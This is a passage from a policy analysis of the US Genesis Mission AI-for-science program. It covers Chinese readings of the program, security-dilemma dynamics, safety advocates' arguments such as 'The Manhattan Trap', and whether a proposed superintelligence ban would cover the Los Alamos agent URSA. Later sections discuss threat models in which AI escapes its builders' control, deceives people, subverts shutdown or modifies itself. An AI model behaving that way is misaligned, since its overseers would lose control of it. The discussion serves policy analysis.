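| December 2026 or later | The defense authorization act for fiscal 2027 | A program to build AGI, especially one with a role for the Energy Department |
| 31 January 2027 | The public part of the steering committee's report | Advice to build or acquire AGI, with an estimate of the cost |
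| 1 February 2027, a deadline that presidents often miss | The budget request for fiscal 2028 | Tens of billions of dollars for AI training |
| The next yearly revision | The list of Genesis challenges | A challenge to build a general model or automate AI research |
| When Solstice opens | Which projects get its computing time | One project using much of the machine for months without publishing any science |
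| 31 December 2027, when the steering committee ends | What Congress puts in its place | A permanent office with the power to run an AGI project |

The public part of the steering committee's report may be the most useful of these, because the law requires the Pentagon to release it. If the deadline passes without a report, the reason is more likely to be delay than secrecy, because the committee has so little support.

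Other signs could appear at any time. A DX rating for AI chips would show that the government was putting its own AI projects ahead of the companies' customers. If dozens of well-known researchers left frontier AI companies for the national laboratories, they would begin to fill the biggest gap in staff. The most convincing sign would be a contract that lets officials decide when a company starts and stops training a general model and gives the government the finished weights.

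## How do Chinese analysts and officials read it?

The Chinese government has to respond to the Genesis Mission without knowing whether anyone in Washington will ever turn it into an AGI program. If Chinese leaders concluded that it was an attempt to build AGI, they might start their own, which could help cause an AGI race even if they were wrong.

### Li Yan's analysis

One of the most detailed Chinese assessments is Li Yan's *America's Genesis Mission* (2025), which appeared on 10 December, 16 days after the order. Li directs the institute for technology and cybersecurity at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a Beijing think tank that Western specialists generally link to the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence agency. Li is probably closer to the government than most professors, though the article isn't a government statement.

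Li thinks the United States aimed the program at China. In Li's account, American officials have realized that restricting chip exports and relying on the biggest technology companies won't keep the country ahead, because Chinese models such as DeepSeek and Qwen improved despite the restrictions. Li says "AI for science" was missing from that strategy, and that the government has to step in because companies avoid slow basic research that may never make money. Li considers the plan sensible. But the article goes too far in saying that the order admits American science lags behind China, since the order names no country, as Li had pointed out earlier.

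Li mainly objects to the comparison with the Manhattan Project. In wartime, the United States and its allies could work in secret on a single weapon, but researchers, money and technology now move between countries, and Li argues that no state can monopolize them. AI for science also has no single breakthrough to aim for, because it depends on constant improvements in data, algorithms and computing, and its value comes from use across society. In building a central national platform, the United States therefore probably underestimates how decentralized innovation is. Li concludes that the Manhattan Project label "seems little more than a political rallying point" and may hide the program's real difficulties.

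Li names three difficulties:

- Funding: the program needs steady money for years, but the administration has cut federal research and Trump's time in office is limited.
- Energy: officials want AI to solve energy problems, but training models and running automated experiments use a lot of electricity, and the American grid is old.
- Coordination: agencies, laboratories, universities and companies would all have to share valuable data and intellectual property.

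The doubts about funding and coordination have proved well founded. Congress rejected the $1.2 billion request for the office behind Genesis, and getting participants onto a single sign-on system took months. The energy problem is harder to judge, because Solstice, the largest planned machine, doesn't seem to have come online.

Li never describes Genesis as an AGI project. This shows how a well-placed Chinese analyst reads the program in public, but it is weaker evidence of what the program is, because Li was working from the same public order as everyone else. Li may also have had reasons to play the program down, since an article that makes an American program look overhyped serves China's interests. Analysts could express more worry when advising Chinese leaders.

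### Other Chinese readings

Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai take the Manhattan comparison more seriously. In *National Mobilization for the AI Era*, Xin, Yao and colleagues (2026) call Genesis "a nationwide mobilization comparable to the Apollo Program and the Manhattan Project", based on its policy intensity and organizational scale. They first published this in Chinese a month after the order, and the program's budget has not supported the comparison. But in their view the mobilization is for science, with the United States aiming to make AI the core engine of discovery and rebuild its research system around it.

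In *从技术到权力* ("From Technology to Power"; 蔡 and 王, 2026), Cai Cuihong and Wang Yibo argue that earlier administrations treated AI as a tool for American development, whereas Trump treats a lead in AI as part of national power itself, much like a large economy or military budget. They list Genesis under energy, beside data centers and chips, as one of the material foundations of this power. They write that its purpose is to achieve scientific breakthroughs that strengthen American technological leadership. They cite the Fudan study for the comparison with Apollo and the Manhattan Project, but Wang worked on both papers, so they are not independent judgments.

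One Chinese scholar, Tongji University professor Lu Chuanying, does connect Genesis to AGI, in an essay in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a collection from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy. According to the Chinese edition, *中美人工智能发展、应用与治理* (肖, 孙 and colleagues, 2026), the center also does commissioned research for China's foreign, science and finance ministries.

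Lu describes American policy as a "model-centric path" that concentrates resources on better models and treats AGI as the ultimate goal. Genesis is the latest in a series of policies that Lu traces back to 2016. It is meant to use frontier models in national research projects, so that their general abilities lead to discoveries sooner. A handful of companies do most of the technical work, while the government plans, funds basic research and regulates safety. Lu presents this as an open race whose results Genesis applies, and doesn't suggest that anyone is hiding it.

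Lu also uses "AGI" very broadly. Lu counts a 2016 Obama administration report as groundwork for AGI and describes China as having its own path to AGI, even though Lu says China's strategy documents don't explicitly use the concept. If the term is used this way, almost any large national AI policy is a step toward AGI, so readers can learn little about Genesis in particular from the label.

Chinese analysts have applied the AGI label more pointedly to another American project, Stargate. Private companies announced this plan to spend $500 billion on AI data centers in January 2025, with Trump's support. In *美国“星际之门项目”对我国AI发展带来的挑战与启示* (李 and 杨, 2025), a study for China's science ministry, Li Shushu and Yang Guoliang of the Chinese Academy of Sciences write that Stargate was meant to speed up the development of AGI. Since Chinese policy writers are evidently willing to call an American project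 an AGI effort, it is a little more significant that most of them don't say this about Genesis.

*美国正式启动创世纪计划* (2026), an article on the commercial technology site Huxiu (虎嗅网), states most explicitly that Genesis is not about training a bigger chatbot, although its headline includes the phrase "the Manhattan of the AI era." The article's question is whether the United States can build the world's fastest machine for scientific discovery. It also reports scientists' fears that quickly cutting weak projects, a practice the program borrowed from venture capital, will hurt long-term research.

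| Author | How official | Closest reading |
|---|---|---|
| Li | Researcher at a think tank linked to the state | Applied science with race rhetoric |
| Xin and colleagues | University researchers | Applied science on a national scale |
| Cai and Wang | University researchers | Applied science that serves a wider race for power |
| Lu | University professor, writing for a center that advises ministries | Open race project |
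| 虎嗅网 | Commercial site | Applied science, with high stakes for the race |

None of these authors presents Genesis as a disguised AGI program or a convertible base.

Chinese government spokespeople have commented on American AI when it affected China's security or when a journalist asked about it. In March 2026, responding to reports that the Pentagon wanted AI tools to search Chinese power grids for weaknesses, the foreign ministry called the United States the leading source of instability in cyberspace (*Foreign Ministry Spokesperson’s Remarks on the U.S. Using AI to Empower Cyberattacks*, 2026). Later that month a defense ministry spokesman warned against letting algorithms decide who lives and dies, according to a bilingual transcript on Tencent News (*人工智能军事应用应坚持由人主导、防止失控*). Neither statement was about Genesis, and if either ministry has taken a public position on the program, it is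 not well known.

### What has China built?

China began its own AI-for-science effort years before Genesis. Goodrich (2026), in *Inside China's "AI for Science" Strategy*, credits the Chinese mathematician E Weinan with coining the term in 2018. The first institute devoted to the field opened in Beijing in 2021, and in March 2023 the science ministry and the national science foundation launched a joint research program. Goodrich also cites a European Commission study that found China ahead of the United States and the European Union in the volume, novelty and impact of AI-driven research. If that is right, Genesis is partly an American attempt to catch up, which is roughly how Li reads it.

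ScienceOne, the closest Chinese equivalent to the Platform, also predates the order. The Chinese Academy of Sciences, the country's main state research organization, unveiled this scientific foundation model in July 2025. It can interpret waveforms and spectra as well as text, according to the academy's *China Unveils the ScienceOne AI Model to Accelerate Scientific Research* (2025). *AI+科学技术让发现提速、转化提效、方法可证* (2025), an article in the Chinese science magazine 科技导报, describes a loop from hypothesis to experiment like the one planned for Genesis. The article reports on the State Council's "AI+" plan of 26 August 2025, in which science and technology came first among six areas of action.

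The clearest candidate for a Chinese reply to the order was an AI research agent that went live on the National Supercomputing Network on 23 December 2025. A scientist describes a task in ordinary language, and the agent breaks it into steps, assigns computing power, runs simulations and writes a report. The Star's *China launches super-powered AI science system* (2026), a South China Morning Post story, says in its headline that China built the system "to take on" Genesis, but the Chinese scientists it quotes don't mention the American program. The agent launched 29 days after the order, far too soon for China to have built the network, which links more than 30 computing centers, in response. The story also calls Genesis "Washington's answer" to the AI+ plan, so it presents each country's program as a reply to the other's.

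The Chinese Academy of Sciences expanded ScienceOne, its AI system for scientific research, in April 2026. AIRCAS's *Chinese Academy of Sciences Unveils AI Model System for Scientific Research* (2026) lists models for eight fields, including mathematics, astronomy and biology. China Services Info's *China rolls out AI system to speed scientific research* describes the new version as a move from scattered projects to a shared platform, a move the Energy Department also wants to make.

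| Program | Before the order | After the order |
|---|---|---|
| National Supercomputing Network | Launched in 2023; platform opened in April 2024 | Research agent with nearly 100 scientific workflows; more than 1,000 institutions could use it |
| ScienceOne | 90 petabytes of data, 170 million papers and over 300 scientific tools | Eight field models, in use at more than 50 institutes for over 100 purposes |
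| Computing cluster for AI in science, in Zhengzhou | No known announcement | The computer maker Sugon announced it, probably in April 2026 |

The Zhengzhou cluster's date is uncertain because Goodrich gives it as April 2016, two years before E coined the term. It is the only entry in the table that might have begun after Genesis, and Goodrich presents it as part of China's existing supercomputing policy. E is now more ambitious. In August 2026 he told a Beijing conference that the field was moving from building tools to reorganizing research as a whole, according to CASAD's *AI for Science Shifts from Efficiency Boost to Systemic Reform of Research* (2026). The Energy Department has a similar goal, but E was working on the idea long before the department announced it.

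### How could a harmless program start a race?

In a security dilemma, a term the political scientist John Herz introduced in 1950, a country takes steps to protect itself and makes another country feel less safe. The other country responds, and both end up less secure, even if neither wanted a contest. Genesis could set off such a cycle as follows:

1. Chinese planners can count American supercomputers and read the order, but they can't see what officials intend. A later president may also intend something else.
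2. The equipment doesn't reveal its purpose. The chips in Solstice could train a model of plasma physics or a general model.
3. The planners therefore judge the program by what it could do, and compare the cost of preparing for nothing with the cost of being unprepared.
4. If they decide to prepare, they buy chips, build data centers and fund general AI.
5. American officials see these preparations but not the reasons for them, and face the same choice.
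6. They expand their own effort, and the Chinese planners conclude that they were right to worry.

The third step can lead to a race even when the planners think the program is probably harmless. Suppose they put the chance of a secret AGI program at only 10%, and that being unprepared for one would do China 100 units of harm, while preparing would do 5. Doing nothing then has an expected harm of 10 units, twice that of preparing, so they should prepare. They would hold back only if they thought the chance was below 5%, so to reassure them, the United States would have to make them more than 95% confident that Genesis is not a secret AGI program.

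These numbers are invented, and the outcome also depends on the form of the preparations. If China answered Genesis with better models of proteins and alloys, the United States would have little to fear and the cycle could stop at the fifth step. The cycle becomes dangerous if China responds with a general model under military control.

Publishing records of who used Solstice could weaken the cycle at the second step by reassuring Chinese analysts about that machine, though not about classified ones.

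Qi Haotian of Peking University thinks missing information is only part of the problem. In another essay in the Tsinghua collection, on military AI, Qi warns that the two countries could "win the race but lose security". Qi says this is worse than an ordinary security dilemma because both governments hope new technology will change the balance in their favor, rather than just trying to preserve their positions.

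If Qi is right, proof that Genesis is a science program would not be enough to prevent a race. Li already believes Genesis is a science program and still sees it as an American attempt to dominate. A government can accept a rival's account of a program and still want to match the program, because leadership in fusion, materials and chips is valuable whether or not AGI follows.

### Did the language change what China does?

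The Manhattan Project comparison and the order's references to a race could worsen the cycle by raising Chinese estimates of American ambition. In public commentary, they mostly seem to have confirmed what Chinese analysts already thought. Li dismissed the comparison and the Fudan researchers took it as a sign of urgency, but both concluded that the United States wants to win in science.

China's official reaction was mild when the United States renamed AI "Super Intelligence", a term that a careless reader could take for an announced goal. *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua, quotes a foreign ministry spokesperson saying on 26 September that China respects the choice and would welcome more exchanges on how AI develops. Four days later, Xinhua's *深读丨美国为何给人工智能改名？* (2026) explained the term to Chinese readers.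 It noted that today's models don't meet the academic standard for superintelligence, and that the machines had not been upgraded overnight.

Other commentators treated the name as a distraction. The scholar Jiang Yuhao argued that the name does nothing about AI's disappointing effect on productivity outside the technology industry, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). An opinion piece on the state website China.com.cn, *改名“超级智能”也绕不开AI治理* (申, 2026), argued in its title that a new name doesn't remove the need to govern AI.

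The foreign ministry had reason to be polite, because the question came just after a state visit. But China's actions at the time don't suggest alarm either. According to ChinaTechNews, on 26 September, four days after Trump announced the new term, the two governments agreed to set up a formal dialogue on AI, with the next session planned for November.

No publicly known government document gives Genesis as the reason for a new Chinese program, and there is no publicly known jump in spending that earlier plans can't explain. Either would be good evidence that American language had changed Chinese behavior. The supercomputing agent and ScienceOne both grew out of older work, and no source ties the Zhengzhou cluster to Genesis. China could have started something in secret, but the public record would probably look much the same if Trump had never signed the order.

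The cycle is easier to see in experts' advice. Li Shushu and Yang, who believed that Stargate was a drive for AGI, recommended that China spend more on research, remove technical bottlenecks and attract top scientists from abroad. On the American side, Goodrich warns that if Washington's effort "loses steam", China could use its progress in AI for science to gain a strategic advantage. Both sides' experts recommend more effort in response to the other country, and officials could act on such advice without believing that the other country is building AGI.

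### Is China racing for AGI?

Many Americans who want a state AGI program, including the US-China commission, assume that there is a race to win. Lu's essay gives reasons to doubt this. While American policy relies on better frontier models, China mainly promotes the use of AI in factories, public services and research. The government builds computing networks, opens up places to apply the technology and coordinates ministries. Lu calls this a "general-purpose infrastructure path", in which AGI is a basic capability to spread through the economy rather than an end goal. The AI+ plan and a January 2026 plan for AI in manufacturing both fit this description. Qi adds that Beijing has repeatedly said it doesn't want an AI arms race, though it might say so even if it did.

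William Hannas, Huey-Meei Chang and Daniel Chou of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology make the opposing case in *Wuhan’s AI Development* (2025). They report that China's top state-funded AI institutes are pursuing AGI by routes other than large language models, including embodied AI, in which a system learns by acting in its surroundings. *China’s “New Generation” AI-Brain Project* (Hannas and Chang, 2021) described a state-backed plan to achieve breakthroughs by modeling human thought and so gain a "first-mover advantage". That was four years before the Genesis order, so Genesis can't have caused China's interest.

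The Chinese Academy of Sciences also wants to advance AI itself, not only apply it. One of its working groups drew up a list of 20 fundamental problems in AI to work on by 2035, published in the Bulletin of Chinese Academy of Sciences (2026), a policy journal the academy sponsors.

The two sides disagree partly about what counts as racing. Lu finds no AGI target in China's national strategy, while Hannas and colleagues find researchers at state-funded institutes who are trying to build AGI. Both can be right, because a government can fund AGI research without making it a national goal or directing a large training run. Even Lu writes that China is cultivating abilities relevant to AGI as part of its industrial policy.

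Neither China's strategy documents nor the Genesis order uses the term AGI. This omission is better evidence against an open race than against a hidden one. Americans who take it as proof that China is hiding an AGI program should expect Chinese planners to draw the same conclusion about Genesis.

If the brain-inspired or embodied AI that China is pursuing could reach AGI with much less computing than language models need, a Chinese state program could be small enough for foreign analysts to miss. No one has shown that these methods can do this, but American planners who can't rule it out have to make the same calculation as Chinese planners looking at Solstice.

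## How do American safety advocates read it?

Many AI safety advocates in the United States think nobody in any country should build superintelligence until researchers know how to control it. A secret government program to build it would be one of the outcomes they most want to prevent, but few of them seem to have written about Genesis.

### A handful of reactions

The best-known groups that campaign on superintelligence include the Future of Life Institute, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), ControlAI and PauseAI. None of them has a well-known position on Genesis, though they do comment on other federal actions. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI President on the White House Executive Order* (2026) quotes its president, Anthony Aguirre, calling the June order on frontier AI "an important step in the right direction", and adds that voluntary frameworks are not enough.

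The warmest response came from Americans for Responsible Innovation, a Washington group that campaigns for AI safeguards. In *Trump Announces Genesis Mission to Accelerate AI*, the group's statement, by MacKenzie, presents the program as support for discovery in fields such as biotechnology, nuclear energy and space, and praises AI as "a game changer for scientific discovery".

The Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, focused on the president's powers. In *The Genesis Mission Executive Order*, Sokhansanj and Arnold (2025) explain that the order assigns responsibilities but can't provide new funding or legal authority, so the full program depends on Congress and others. On this reading, the order matters less than its language suggests. Congress has since rejected the administration's largest request for Genesis, which supports this reading.

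The clearest statement that Genesis is part of an AGI race came from outside the safety movement. *Is America Really at War Over AI*, a column for the legal media company CAFE, claims that the program "assumes we're competing with China to build the most powerful AI" and equates this with a race to AGI. It also suggests that this may be the wrong race, since China seems to be taking another approach. The order's opening supports the claim about competition, but the link to AGI is the column's own interpretation.

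The safety groups' relative silence is slight evidence against the suspicion. They look for signs of a race to superintelligence, and they would probably have campaigned against an obvious one at the Energy Department. But they have small staffs, the frontier AI companies kept them busy in 2026, and they would have had no better view of classified work than anyone else.

### The case for narrow scientific AI

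Some advocates want governments to build powerful scientific AI because it could deliver much of what people hope to get from AGI with less danger. Aguirre made this case in a 2025 essay, *Keep the Future Human*, which describes AGI as a combination of autonomy, generality and intelligence. A system that is strong in one or two of these can still be a tool that people direct. Aguirre thinks the danger comes from combining all three at a high level, because such a system could replace the people who are supposed to supervise it. He would stop before that point and build tools instead.

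Genesis has projects on both sides of Aguirre's line. MALA, the materials model from Sandia, is extremely good at one calculation and has no autonomy or generality. The metal-separation agents from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory have some autonomy but work on a narrow problem. URSA, the Los Alamos research agent, can plan a project in almost any field, write the code and run it, so it has some skill, autonomy and generality. An advocate of narrow AI could welcome most of the program's scientific models and still object to URSA.

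A central disagreement between supporters and opponents of limits on AI is whether narrow tools are enough. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that opposes a ban on superintelligence, argues in *Sanders Casar AI Ban Would Sacrifice American Innovation Competitiveness* (2026) that more capable systems could speed up medical and scientific research. Representative Greg Casar, one of the ban's sponsors, also expects "medical breakthroughs" from AI but thinks the country can have them without superintelligence, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

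Genesis offers some evidence for each of them. MALA's speed doesn't come from general ability, and IFP concluded that many of the challenges need specialized models. But scientists also choose problems, read papers and write code, and URSA helps with these jobs because it probably runs on a general model. The case for stopping short of AGI becomes stronger if most of the gains over the next few years come from tools like MALA, but a country that stopped would give up more if they come from agents like URSA.

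### The Manhattan Trap

Some opponents of a state AGI program argue that it would defeat its own purpose. Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman set out this argument in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), a paper on a possible race between the United States and China to build superintelligence. They start from two beliefs that would justify such a race:

1. Superintelligence would give the country that had it a decisive advantage, enough to overpower any rival.
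2. Governments understand this and act rationally to protect themselves.

Anyone who accepts both beliefs has a strong reason to want their own country to get there first. But Katzke and Futerman argue that they also imply three serious dangers.

The first danger is war. If China believed that an American system was about to make it defenseless, it would have reason to sabotage the project or attack before the system was ready. China would accept more risk to stop the project if it expected the American advantage to be larger. The United States would face the same choice if China were ahead.

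The second is loss of control. A system able to overpower a nuclear-armed state could probably also overpower its builders. They would need to be very sure that it would obey them, but a race leaves them less time to check.

The third is that a country could lose the democracy it wanted to protect even if it won the race. Whoever commanded a system that strong could use it against domestic opponents, courts and legislators as well as foreign armies.

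Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma. Each would prefer that both hold back, but will race if it expects the other to. This differs from a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. A set of invented payoffs shows the difference:

| | The other country holds back | The other country races |
|---|---|---|
| We hold back | 10 | 0 |
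| We race | 8 | 2 |

Racing alone is worth 8, less than the 10 for mutual restraint, because the winner may lose control of its system. Let *p* be the chance that the other country holds back. Holding back is then worth 10*p*, and racing is worth 8*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 6*p* + 2, so holding back is better when *p* is above 50%. Inspections and other compliance checks could raise *p* above that level. If a country expected to control its system and valued racing alone at 12, racing would be better however likely the other country was to hold back.

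So a lot depends on how likely the winner is to keep control. A supporter of a state program could reply that a country with a long lead could spend part of it on safety, which would make winning alone worth more. They could also doubt that any inspection would catch a small secret project. A strong system might still obey, so the second danger needs a separate argument about how hard AI is to control.

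Rejecting the first belief is a less useful reply. Chessen and Martell, for example, don't think AGI would be a "wonder weapon". If they are right, the risk of a preventive attack is much lower, but so is the need for an emergency race.

*The Manhattan Trap* is a criticism of Genesis only if Genesis is a race to superintelligence. The race in the order is for "global technology dominance", which a country can pursue without believing that one system could decide everything. A country can lead in fusion or chip design without making its rivals defenseless. The paper's argument would apply in full if a president turned the program into a superintelligence project, and the risk of an attack would arise even if Chinese leaders wrongly believed that this had happened.

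### One AGI project or several?

Even assuming that AGI is coming anyway, safety advocates disagree about whether the United States and its allies should combine their efforts in one project. In *Should there be just one western AGI project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, compared the options by considering three main effects.

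Hadshar and Davidson thought the overall effect of a single project on racing was unclear. The project would no longer compete with other Western developers, so it could slow down and test its systems. But the Chinese government might see the merger as a declaration of intent and speed up its own work.

They were also unsure about security. A government could concentrate its best protection on one project, but that project would be a more tempting target. The government could also help several companies protect themselves. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a foreign agency has an independent 20% chance of stealing a model from each of five companies. The chance of at least one theft is 1 − 0.8^5, or about 67%, so a single project would be safer if its own risk were lower than that. But if government help cut each company's risk to 5%, the combined risk would fall to about 23%, and the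 single project would be safer only if its risk were below 23%.

Hadshar and Davidson worried most about the third effect, on the concentration of power. A single project would put a small group in control of the only leading system, without the rivals that could otherwise expose a company's abuses and sell comparable AI to everyone else. The rest of society would then have little to bargain with. Mainly for this reason, they guessed that centralizing would do more harm than good, though they were very uncertain. They recommended working on safeguards that would help whether there was one project or several.

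Aschenbrenner reaches the opposite conclusion. He thinks private companies can't protect model weights from a determined foreign intelligence service, and he would rather trust an elected government's chain of command than the head of a start-up. The government has courts, legislators and long-established rules for controlling dangerous weapons, whereas a company's board may answer only to its investors. This is a reasonable argument about formal accountability, but oversight works only if the overseers know what is going on, and Congress knew almost nothing about the original Manhattan Project. A classified AGI project could have more formal overseers than OpenAI but fewer who could see its work.

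Genesis currently does little to centralize AGI development, because its partner companies still compete and keep their own chips and researchers. *Picking the Right Challenges for Genesis Mission*, from the think tank IFP, recommends that Congress require the program to be clear about its concrete goals and then support it. IFP's main interest is scientific productivity, but the advice would also serve safety advocates, because goals that Congress could check would make it harder for an administration to centralize AGI development quietly.

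Safety advocates also have a reason to watch the Energy Department. MIRI thinks the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, which would have the department test advanced AI, would give the government "much-needed situational awareness". It likes that the department would test for scheming and loss of control, and would have to recommend a permanent system of federal oversight within 360 days. But the department would then be judging the dangers of advanced AI while promoting AI through Genesis. Congress split up one of the department's predecessors, the Atomic Energy Commission, in 1974 largely because it both promoted and regulated nuclear power.

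### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders and Casar would give the job to a new Department of Artificial Intelligence. They introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026. Some employees of AI companies support the bill, including Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, who called an existential catastrophe the "most likely outcome" of the current path, according to Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. Cappelletti also reports that the bill is unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress. Not every safety group supports it. The head of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the sponsors but told Roll Call that he wanted "a more measured approach".

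The bill is still useful for judging Genesis because its sponsors had to describe the systems they fear in legal terms. They set three limits.

According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), the bill would permanently ban superintelligence, defined as a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. An earlier summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Sanders and Casar), describes a stricter ban on systems that "match or exceed" people across a broad range of tasks, which would include AGI.

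**Precursor traits.** The bill would also ban any system with any one of six traits that "could lead to" superintelligence. The first is the ability to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026). Four others are getting around restrictions to hack into computers, helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving people, and modifying its own functions. The sixth is probably the ability to subvert shutdown commands, which the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* lists among the banned abilities.

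Work on any system trained with 10^25 or more operations would pause until the new department had staff and rules. After that, companies that build or sell such systems would need a charter.

### Would the ban reach URSA?

URSA is the best Genesis project to test because it is one of the program's most general systems and scientists already use it.

URSA probably isn't superintelligence under the bill as introduced. It can help with research in many fields, but nothing in the Energy Department's account suggests that it beats people at most tasks. The summary's stricter wording would be harder to comply with, because it also covers a system that someone could "easily" modify to match human performance. Los Alamos could replace URSA's language model with a better one without changing the rest of the system.

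The first precursor trait is a much bigger problem. URSA already has the skills that AI research requires. Los Alamos uses them in other fields, but the bill's test is what a system can do. *Reason* points out that "greatly" applies only to accelerating research, so a system that automates AI research could break the law without speeding it up much. When the sponsors announced the bill, they said that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI". If URSA runs on one of those models, it almost certainly has the trait.

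One trait is enough, but URSA might have others. Its language model may be able to deceive users, and an agent that writes code could change its own program if the laboratory let it.

The pause would affect URSA less directly. Its language model may well have taken more than 10^25 operations to train, in which case the company that made it would have to stop developing it. Los Alamos might be able to keep using an existing copy under the pause, but the precursor ban covers possession as well as development, funding and deployment.

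The Energy Department could argue that the ban doesn't apply to it. Reason describes a ban on what a "person" may do, and courts normally presume that "person" in a federal law doesn't include the government, as the Supreme Court did with the Postal Service in *Return Mail v. United States Postal Service* (2019). But the sponsors' summary says "person or entity", which may be broader. Los Alamos would have a weaker defense, because a private contractor, Triad National Security, runs the laboratory and employs its scientists. Criminal penalties would cover reckless as well as intentional violations and could reach 20 years in prison.

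So the ban, read literally, would probably cover URSA. Los Alamos couldn't easily avoid this by removing URSA's ability to do AI research, because the same reading, coding and planning skills make it useful for fusion.

The results for other Genesis work vary a lot.

| Genesis work | Superintelligence | Precursor traits | Pause at 10^25 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| MALA | No | None apparent | Almost certainly not |
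| TREASURE | No | None apparent | Only if Fermilab trains a very large model |
| URSA | Probably not | Probably, for AI research | Probably, for its language model |
| Agents that analyze software | Probably not | Possibly, for hacking | Probably, if they use a frontier model |
| AI that designs nuclear weapon components | No | Yes, for weapon design | Only if it uses or becomes a very large model |

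Robotic chemistry laboratories would probably pass. The White House says in *President Trump Launches the Genesis Mission to Accelerate AI for Scientific Discovery* (2025) that the Platform will "automate experiment design", but the first trait concerns only research on AI. A tool for designing warhead parts would fail even if it could do nothing else. The pause could also apply to narrow models, because it depends on training compute. At the speed assumed earlier, Solstice would reach 10^25 operations in about 28 hours, whether it was training a model on plasma physics or English.

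Coverage by the bill is therefore poor evidence that a project is part of an AGI program. The sponsors say the ban would cover models that companies already sell, so any laboratory that built an agent on one of them would risk breaking it. The reasons a project is covered are better evidence. The weapons tools are covered because of what they help people design, and URSA is covered because of general abilities that probably come from a company's model. Neither reason shows that the government has trained a general model.

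Casar now also wants a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs and builds better AI. Such a bill could spare the weapons tools and most uses of URSA, but its effect on Genesis would depend heavily on its wording. According to Reason, the existing bill uses that term once and never defines it. If Congress banned self-improving AI, the Energy Department would have to define the "self-improving AI models" it says it wants.
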